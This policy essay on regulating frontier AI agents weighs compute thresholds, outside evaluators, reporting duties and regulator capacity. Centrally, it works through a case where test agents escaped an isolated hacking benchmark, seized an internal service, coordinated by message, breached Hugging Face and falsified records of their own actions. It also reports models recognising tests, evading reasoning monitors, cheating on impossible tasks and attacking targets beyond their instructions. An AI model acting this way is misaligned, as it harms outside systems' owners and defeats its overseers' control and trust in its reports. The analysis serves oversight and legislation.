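A system's performance also depends on where it is tested. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine business. At first it lost money. An improved version with better oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system then lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Testing it only at Anthropic would have given the wrong idea of how it would perform among strangers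 who were trying to trick it.

### When the model knows it is in a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and made the cars run cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them. A language model might also learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them, without anyone intending it, because its training data includes many descriptions of AI tests and its training may reward behaving well in them.

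Bengio and colleagues had already reported that models were getting better at telling tests from real use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment it was being tested in. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. It was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The document does not establish that the model deliberately did badly in the tests it recognised. But if a model recognises a test, its examiners have less reason to assume that it would behave the same way elsewhere.

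A test that finds a dangerous ability is much more informative than one that finds none. If a model walks a tester through breaking into a power company's network, it can certainly do that. If it fails, it may be unable to, but the testers may also have used the wrong software or asked in the wrong way, or the model may have held back. So a regulator can reasonably impose duties on a developer when a test finds a dangerous ability, but should be slow to lift them when a test finds none. Safety cases that rely on a model's inability to cause a catastrophe are weak for the same reason.

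METR found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported bad behaviour that the model made little effort to hide. A future model that cheated much less would be harder to interpret, since it might be better behaved or only better at avoiding detection. METR thinks nobody could tell which from a test before release, because finding out takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

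### Laws written for ignorance

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct once they know more. Legislators can follow this advice in several ways, but each makes it harder for a company to know in advance what the law will require.

The simplest option is to let an agency revise the threshold. The ban bill would have the new department adjust its threshold every year, and the EU's AI Office can raise or lower the one it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel meet regularly and use capability tests to decide where to set the threshold, but not to decide whether a particular model has crossed it. If the threshold can change, a company could plan a training run for a year and find, halfway through the run, that it needs permission. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the threshold in force on the day a run starts,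 though companies would then hurry to start before each revision.

Under S. 2938, the Senate bill for a federal testing programme, the definition would stay at 10^26 operations unless Congress approved a different one proposed by the Energy Secretary, according to Congress Docket. This would give companies much more certainty. But if Congress took two years to approve a change and efficiency improved threefold a year, the same ability would by then take a ninth of the computation.

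A relative threshold would rise automatically with the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would keep growing. But a company's duties would then depend on a competitor's training run, which the competitor may be keeping secret. An agency with access to every company's reports could solve this by publishing the threshold each January.

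Expiry dates force legislators to look at a law again, but they also mean that a law can lapse without anyone deciding that it failed. In July 2023 the American programme for protecting chemical plants against terrorists lapsed, and officials lost their power to inspect the plants. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. An AI law with an expiry date could lapse in the same way, and companies might put off expensive safeguards in the hope that it would. Letting only the threshold expire would be safer, with the agency setting a new one if Congress did nothing. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would instead have officials test models first and recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days.

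Legislators can also combine triggers, and it matters whether they join them with "and" or "or". The FRONTIER Act uses "and", so a company with no revenue stays out of its upper groups. The EU uses "or", since the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk because of its abilities. The EU's approach seems better, because a size threshold covers systems nobody understands yet and testing covers small ones that turn out to be dangerous. The EU also lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model poses no such risk, but officials should rarely accept that argument based on tests alone. This approach leaves developers of smaller models less certain of their duties. A university could release a model in good faith and learn three months later that it had a frontier developer's duties.

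Finally, a law could give outside evaluators ongoing access to the companies. EU legislators drafted the AI Act before AI agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its rules suit a product that stays much the same after release. Reed, Austria and colleagues point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that an agent can choose its own methods and recruit other AI systems to help, and that its behaviour can drift over many interactions. A single check before release could therefore be out of date within weeks.

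METR's work shows what an outside evaluator can learn when companies give it access. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, as it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey.

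From August to October, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. METR's November report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence included three unreleased models, which no outsider could have tested. On the company's index, METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 in Anthropic's own safety document for Haiku 5.5, and said its figure was higher because it included the unreleased models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3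 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The two findings may both be right, because they concern different months and METR's range is wide. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic had already disclosed most of the speed-up, so METR's access mainly added an outside check on the company's figure and a rough estimate that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the speed-up.

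The public learned less from it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about Sol's risks that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI did not do so, but that nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could require evaluators to give the regulator everything and the public a summary, which would protect trade secrets without letting the company decide what officials see.

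Standing access gives companies the least legal certainty, because a company can count its computing operations in advance but cannot predict an evaluator's opinion. Legislators could limit the effect of this uncertainty by letting an adverse finding trigger only a short review, with stricter duties to follow if officials agreed with the finding. They could also ask for measurements that leave less room for opinion. OpenAI wants the law to make AI companies track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their own research. If every company used the same indicators, officials could at least follow the trend, even when they disagreed about what a particular model could do.

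## One breach tested against each set of rules

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its newest models could hack. The models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off so that the scores would show their full ability. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and outside investigators have both described the attack in detail, so it is a good case for checking what each set of rules would have done.

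### From the first warning to the disclosure

OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. In May, agents in training runs had started leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed around the end of the month. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, restricted what agents could do with it, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

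Agents reached the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face a day later, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated its own agents, and by 20 July it had found that they held credentials Hugging Face already knew were stolen. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, a research prototype it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

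OpenAI also invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were trying to cheat. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR checked, agents had made small falsifications to the record of their own actions.

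METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI chose which dates METR could study and could remove confidential information, though METR says every important removal was mentioned. METR did not examine how OpenAI had responded to the attack, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. That account is still unflattering enough that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a company that missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

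### Eight answers

The table shows what each set of rules would have required if it had been in force that July. Only California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and ordinary liability law were actually in force. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to Sol, so I assume it was large enough to meet every compute threshold, although this is less certain for the laws that set theirs at 10^26 operations.

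| Rules | Would they have applied? | What they would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Ban bill | Yes to training the prototype, unclear for testing it afterwards | No training during the pause |
| Approval before release (Gottheimer's bill) | Not to the prototype | Nothing, unless OpenAI decided to release it |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if this was a "loss of control" | A report within 72 hours and outside checks that cover internal use |
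| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | If it had applied, a report within 15 days and possibly a shutdown |
| California SB 53 | Partly | Following OpenAI's own safety framework, but probably no incident report |
| EU AI Act | Probably to Sol, doubtful for the prototype | Managing serious risks and reporting serious incidents |
| White House accord | Yes | Monitoring, with internal and outside checks, but no report to the government |
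| Liability | Yes | Compensation, if Hugging Face sued and won |

Unlike Gottheimer's bill, a licence for training would have covered the prototype, and officials could have asked whether the test computers were cut off from the internet. OpenAI thought they were adequately isolated and would presumably have said so.

The accord comes closest to describing this accident, since its signatories promise to make sure their models do not get into other computer systems unexpectedly. An internal team assigned to check the monitoring might have asked why the test continued after 27 June. But the accord would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or the government anything.

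Liability suits this breach better than it would suit a catastrophe. The damage was small compared with OpenAI's assets, and there was an obvious victim. Hugging Face could cite the alerts of 27 June and 5 July as evidence of carelessness. It did not know whom to sue until OpenAI came forward, although it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence and might have worked it out. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. That would matter in a criminal case, but a company can be negligent without meaning harm.

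### The phrases that decide it

The AI Kill Switch Act would cover incidents only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors, Lieu and Moran, cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced the bill on 23 July, but Fox News concluded that the breach would probably not trigger it. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) pointed out that the draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had told anyone about the breach. The drafters therefore could not have had it in mind. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu still wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year.

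A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because the U.S. House of Representatives draft defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and the agents escaped from theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase instead. The lawyer's better argument is that breaking into Hugging Face was never part of the test. OpenAI would reply that the agents did it to pass the test, and I don't know which side a court would take.

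The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others, which rules out the prototype. It might not rule out Sol, because one of the Sol agents ran code on a Hugging Face server. But the company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Sol came out in 2026. If "technology" means a particular model, the bill would cover no model in the year of its release. The government would have to persuade a court that "technology" means something broader, such as ChatGPT as a whole.

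Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He has a point, because OpenAI could already have stopped ExploitGym at any time, and its staff considered doing so on 27 June. They lacked a reason to think it was necessary, and a legal power to order a shutdown would not have given them one. A duty to report the June alert to someone less committed to finishing the test might have provided that reason.

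Reporting duties depend on the definition of an incident. In California and New York, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so those rules probably would not have required OpenAI to report the breach. The FRONTIER Act lists the same kinds of incident without the condition about injury, so OpenAI probably would have had to report the breach under it.

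All three texts also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not falsified records, so this exclusion probably would not protect OpenAI, though the Kill Switch Act's broader wording might. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to prove from a few small falsifications.

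The FRONTIER Act's definitions do not explain what "loss of control" means. OpenAI could argue that it never lost control of agents it could switch off. Officials could answer that the agents had spent days inside another company's systems without OpenAI knowing. A company has 72 hours to report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the meaning would also have settled the deadline:

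- If OpenAI had enough facts only on 20 July, the report was due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had told the whole world.
- If an agent that seizes part of its developer's own systems is already out of control, the facts OpenAI found on 5 July were enough. The report was due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face's systems began.

Three days would have given officials very little time to read a report and act on it, but they would have had a chance. The Commerce Department should therefore define loss of control to include a takeover of the developer's own systems. The Act would also let the department order an extra assessment of one of the largest developers after a critical incident. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR thinks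 a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI let METR in voluntarily in July.

An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Commerce Secretary would have had to find a risk of harm on the scale of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to limited internal datasets and several credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

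The ban bill's pause includes a ban on training which, as The Standard describes it, would have stopped the training runs in which agents misbehaved in May. But if OpenAI had finished training the prototype before the pause began, running it in ExploitGym would be illegal only if "deploying" a model includes using it inside the company. According to the sponsors' press release, reproduced by the Orlando Advocate, the new department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of abilities such as unauthorised hacking. That would cover a model under test, but the department would need staff first, and the pause is meant for the period before it has them.

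### Harm before release

A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would have missed most of this breach. The agents first misbehaved in training, the attack happened during testing, and the model mainly responsible was never for sale. The EU's AI Act has the same problem, because its duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that put a model on the market. Those companies must consider risks from the model's development as well as its use, which helps with a model like Sol, but it is much less clear that the Act covers a prototype that stays in the laboratory.

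This gap matters more for human-level AI than for ordinary products. A company that built such a system would probably use it for its own research before selling it, and Good's feedback loop could run entirely inside the company. Release rules also give a company a small reason to keep a worrying model in-house, where it can still make money from the model's work without needing approval.

Rules on internal work have drawbacks too. A hacking test is useful only if the model is free to try, and a company that had to report every success would probably run fewer tests. I would keep the testing exemption for an agent that broke into a practice target, but not for one that entered a system whose owner had not agreed to take part. The July attack would then not be exempt, though California and New York would also have to drop their injury condition before it counted as a loss of control. The takeover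 of OpenAI's own service, which staff discovered on 5 July, would still need a separate, confidential report.

Designing a whole system of regulation around this breach would be a mistake. Neither model was human-level by most definitions, the harm was limited, and the agents left enough traces for two companies to find them, which a more capable system might not do. The table would also change for other kinds of harm. If a criminal used a publicly available model to make a weapon, approval before release would look much better and rules on internal testing much worse.

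It is also impossible to tell from one breach how often breaches happen. MeriTalk lists three incidents at Anthropic and one at Meta, so OpenAI was not uniquely careless. But outsiders know about the accidents that companies noticed and disclosed, not how many tests went smoothly. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties cited escapes like these in September when they urged their leaders to speed up AI bills. The incidents are a good reason to hurry with reporting rules in particular, since those would produce the missing count of smooth tests.

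### The Medicare portal

A second OpenAI case shows what a reporting deadline can and cannot fix. In June 2026 there was unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, but the Australian government was not informed until 10 September.

Even if OpenAI found out on the last day of August, ten days passed before the government knew. That is more than three times the 72 hours allowed by the FRONTIER Act and the New York and Illinois laws. California's 15 days would also have run out if OpenAI knew before 26 August. Here too, access that injures nobody may not meet the definition of a reportable incident in any of those three states. OpenAI may have needed some of the time to work out what had happened, but the dates alone don't show whether it did.

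No deadline of this kind would have shortened the wait of at least a month between June and August. Each deadline starts when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. Auditors could help by checking whether a company keeps complete records of what its agents do and how quickly anyone reads them.

A report under the American rules would also have gone to an American office, and the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules don't require the developer to warn the owner of the system its agents entered. Data-breach laws already require companies to notify people whose records have been exposed. Legislators could likewise require AI developers to tell the owner of any outside system their agents enter without permission, wherever the owner is. Hugging Face got that warning on the day OpenAI made the connection, but Australia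 had to wait.

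## Do regulators have the skill, independence and political support?

An incident report is useful only if the officials who receive it can tell what happened and are free to act on it. Three public bodies examine frontier models. The US Commerce Department has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the European Commission has its AI Office. Of the three, only the AI Office can legally compel a company to hand over documents or give access to a model.

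### Staff, money and access

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the American figure at $15 million. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024. At that rate, either American sum would have paid for roughly a day of OpenAI's research computing, and the British budget for about six days.

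Running AI tests is expensive, and a cheap test can give the wrong answer, so a regulator needs a substantial testing budget even though it doesn't need to be as rich as the firms it regulates. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which the British institute made this point about hacking. Suppose a model can break into a certain network in one attempt out of 50. A tester who can afford ten attempts has an 82 per cent chance (0.98^10) of seeing the model fail every time, and may report that it lacks the skill. A criminal who can afford 200 attempts has a 98 per cent chance of getting in.

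Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, thinks the American centre needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In January the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told him the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but Congress would still have to vote to provide the money.

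Governments also struggle to match what AI companies pay. The British institute offers most recruits a salary between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a pension contribution of about 29 per cent. American civil service scales mostly stop just below $200,000. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs at $300,000 or more, excluding shares.

Some people still take a pay cut to work for government. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office hired one specialist from Google and another from the British institute, so governments also compete with each other for staff.

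The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, but many of them work on promoting AI or on other policies. Over 40 are in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The two units that deal with regulation and advanced models employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The nonprofit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff in 2024 for 94 working reactors, or roughly 30 for each, while the two EU units have about two people for each of the 30 or so AI companies the EU has questioned. Most of those companies need far less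 attention than a reactor, but OpenAI might need more.

A government tester can also make comparisons that a single company cannot, because it sees different companies' models. The British institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, said that its testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried. One model's safeguards lasted about ten minutes, while those of a model released six months later lasted more than seven hours.

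In September 2026 the institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers would have had the safeguards, so the figures do not measure how often the released model would do this. But a regulator would want to know, before the next model arrived, that Astra was more likely than Sol to exceed its instructions in the same test.

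The institute can do this work only while companies keep agreeing to it, and the American centre also relies on voluntary agreements. A company that disliked a finding could decline to take part next time. In May the American centre added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

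Officials also lack a settled way to test agents. Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass that test despite making a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step, which takes longer.

### What regulators have done so far

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. By 26 August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia about their safety measures, their security and how they trained their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

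On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but officials still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The office asked how many incidents there had been, where Europe was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

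The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the replies. It had not yet fined anyone or restricted a model.

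The Commission may struggle to prove its case because the AI Act exempts some research and, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), may not cover models that escape from testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument succeeds, European law will cover at least some accidents that happen before release.

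Four months of questions is not slow for a new regulator, and formal cases take much longer. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X, Musk's social network, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. At that pace, a decision on the Hugging Face attack would come around the end of 2028. The Commission can restrict a dangerous model sooner, but it would need evidence. Some of the most demanding duties in the Act depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter, supported by Russell and others, that asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computation a company has used.

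The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the agency is likely to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. The investigation could establish whether breaking a safety promise counts as deceiving customers, but it has not yet produced a public finding.

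There is even less to report from the states. Virkkunen said in November that several states were investigating AI companies, without naming any. Of the three state frontier AI laws, only California's is in force, so other states would have to rely on older laws, such as those against deceiving consumers.

### Who the testers answer to

The American centre lost two directors in four months. The government hired the first in April and fired him within days. The second, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the parent institute has run the centre temporarily since then.

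It also stopped publishing its findings. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on models while they carried out the president's June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised the reports in a letter to two White House officials, Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior members of the centre would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross.

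The Associated Press found that some observers think this move could bring the centre more influence and money. They may be right, and an agency without influence is of little use. Critics worry that officials could soften or bury a finding that embarrassed the industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether that has happened, because the centre no longer publishes the reports they would need to check.

The centre's official duties also conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists both evaluating models for security risks and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If the centre found a serious flaw in an American model just as the EU was deciding whether to restrict it, publishing the finding would serve the first duty and undermine the second. The Atomic Energy Commission had a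 similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

### How an industry bends its regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift towards the interests of the firms it regulates, with or without bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that a rule can be worth millions to a few firms and cost each member of the public only a few dollars, so the firms have much more reason to lobby. Officials may also hope for a job in the industry, or depend on it for information. The US aviation regulator, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX because it lacked the staff and expertise to do everything itself.

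AI regulators depend on industry knowledge at least as much. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy such as lobbying in 13. Ten experts mentioned influence over academic researchers, and nine mentioned control of information.

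These experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The study records the opinions of a small group interviewed before the events of 2025 and 2026, so it cannot establish how much influence companies really had. It is still a useful correction to the common assumption that a captured regulator would be strict and keep out small competitors, because a company may benefit just as much from a regulator that does very little.

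### Why companies ask for rules

Several AI companies have asked for more oversight. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. Employees made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Trump dismissed the worries as the work of "negative forces", Hindustan Times reported.

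The executives may simply be frightened. They have seen their own agents escape from tests, and a rule for everyone would let them slow down without falling behind. But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. An agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies by giving others fewer chances to overtake them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry-led standards, as Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Such standards would give the strongest companies a large say in what everyone else must do.

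Critics were already arguing in 2023 that rules would benefit only the biggest companies. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during that year's Bletchley Park summit, replied that some of those companies' challengers also wanted the government to intervene.

Both explanations can be true. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the FDA. Its smaller rivals opposed the law, partly because limits on advertising would make it harder to win customers from the leading brand. The law probably protected Philip Morris's position, but it also banned most flavoured cigarettes, which appealed to teenagers. So a legislator who knew an executive's motive would still have to judge the rule itself.

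Motives matter more when officials rely on a company's account of the danger. Some kinds of evidence would help to separate alarm from self-interest:

- **What the company does in private.** In 2023 *Time* magazine found that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047 in California and said that such rules should be federal. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own company.
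- **Whether it accepts rules that mainly cost itself.** A company that only wanted a moat would gain little from the FRONTIER Act's continuous checks, which would fall only on the largest developers. It would gain more from limits on open-weight models, which are its cheapest competition. This test is imperfect, because someone who was sincerely worried might want those limits too.
- **What it gives up.** OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which must have cost it sales. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when the promise became expensive to keep. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone, left before his shares had vested, NDTV reported.

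Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it is little evidence about his former employer. Internal documents would be more useful, for instance if they showed managers discussing which competitors a proposed rule would hurt. Ferguson can demand such documents in his investigation, so he is unusually well placed to check his own warning. But he also helps lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which aims to keep America ahead in AI, so the companies and their critics both have some reason to doubt his neutrality.

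### Laws and models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began more than five years later. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for models that the original proposal had barely covered. California was much faster, with SB 53 taking effect about a year after it was introduced, though it followed the failure of SB 1047. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in about half a year.

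The British institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, the length would grow roughly sevenfold in the time California takes to pass a law like SB 53, and about fiftyfold in the two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's powers. Naam's figures suggest slower progress on real work, so these multiples are probably too high for ordinary jobs. Even so, a detailed rule about a particular model will usually be out of date when it takes effect.

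Officials with existing powers can move quickly. The Commission sent its first questions within four weeks of gaining enforcement powers, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without any new law. Legislators therefore have good reason to grant general powers early and settle the details later. But the more discretion officials have, the more it matters whether they are competent and independent, and the American centre's year does not inspire much confidence in either.

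### Congress after the midterms

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

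Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, thinks 60 Senate votes are within reach but 67 are not, at least for rules strict enough to slow the largest companies. He suggests putting AI provisions into bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the yearly defence bill, and thinks funding for the American testing centre is the obvious one to include. Congress could also hold hearings without the president's agreement and make company staff answer under oath about incidents and safety tests.

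US public opinion favours action. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slowed development.

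Respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast, though, and they might disagree about a particular law. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills, and someone who votes against a nearby data centre does not necessarily want frontier models to require a licence.

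Committee chairs may also slow Congress down. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, would not rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs lobbied against it to protect their own committees' powers, Lau and colleagues report. The Senate has not decided whether to create an AI committee either. Congress has a poor record of consolidating oversight. In 2004 the September 11 commission advised it to concentrate oversight of homeland security in fewer committees, but a decade later the Department of Homeland Security still answered to about a hundred committees and subcommittees.

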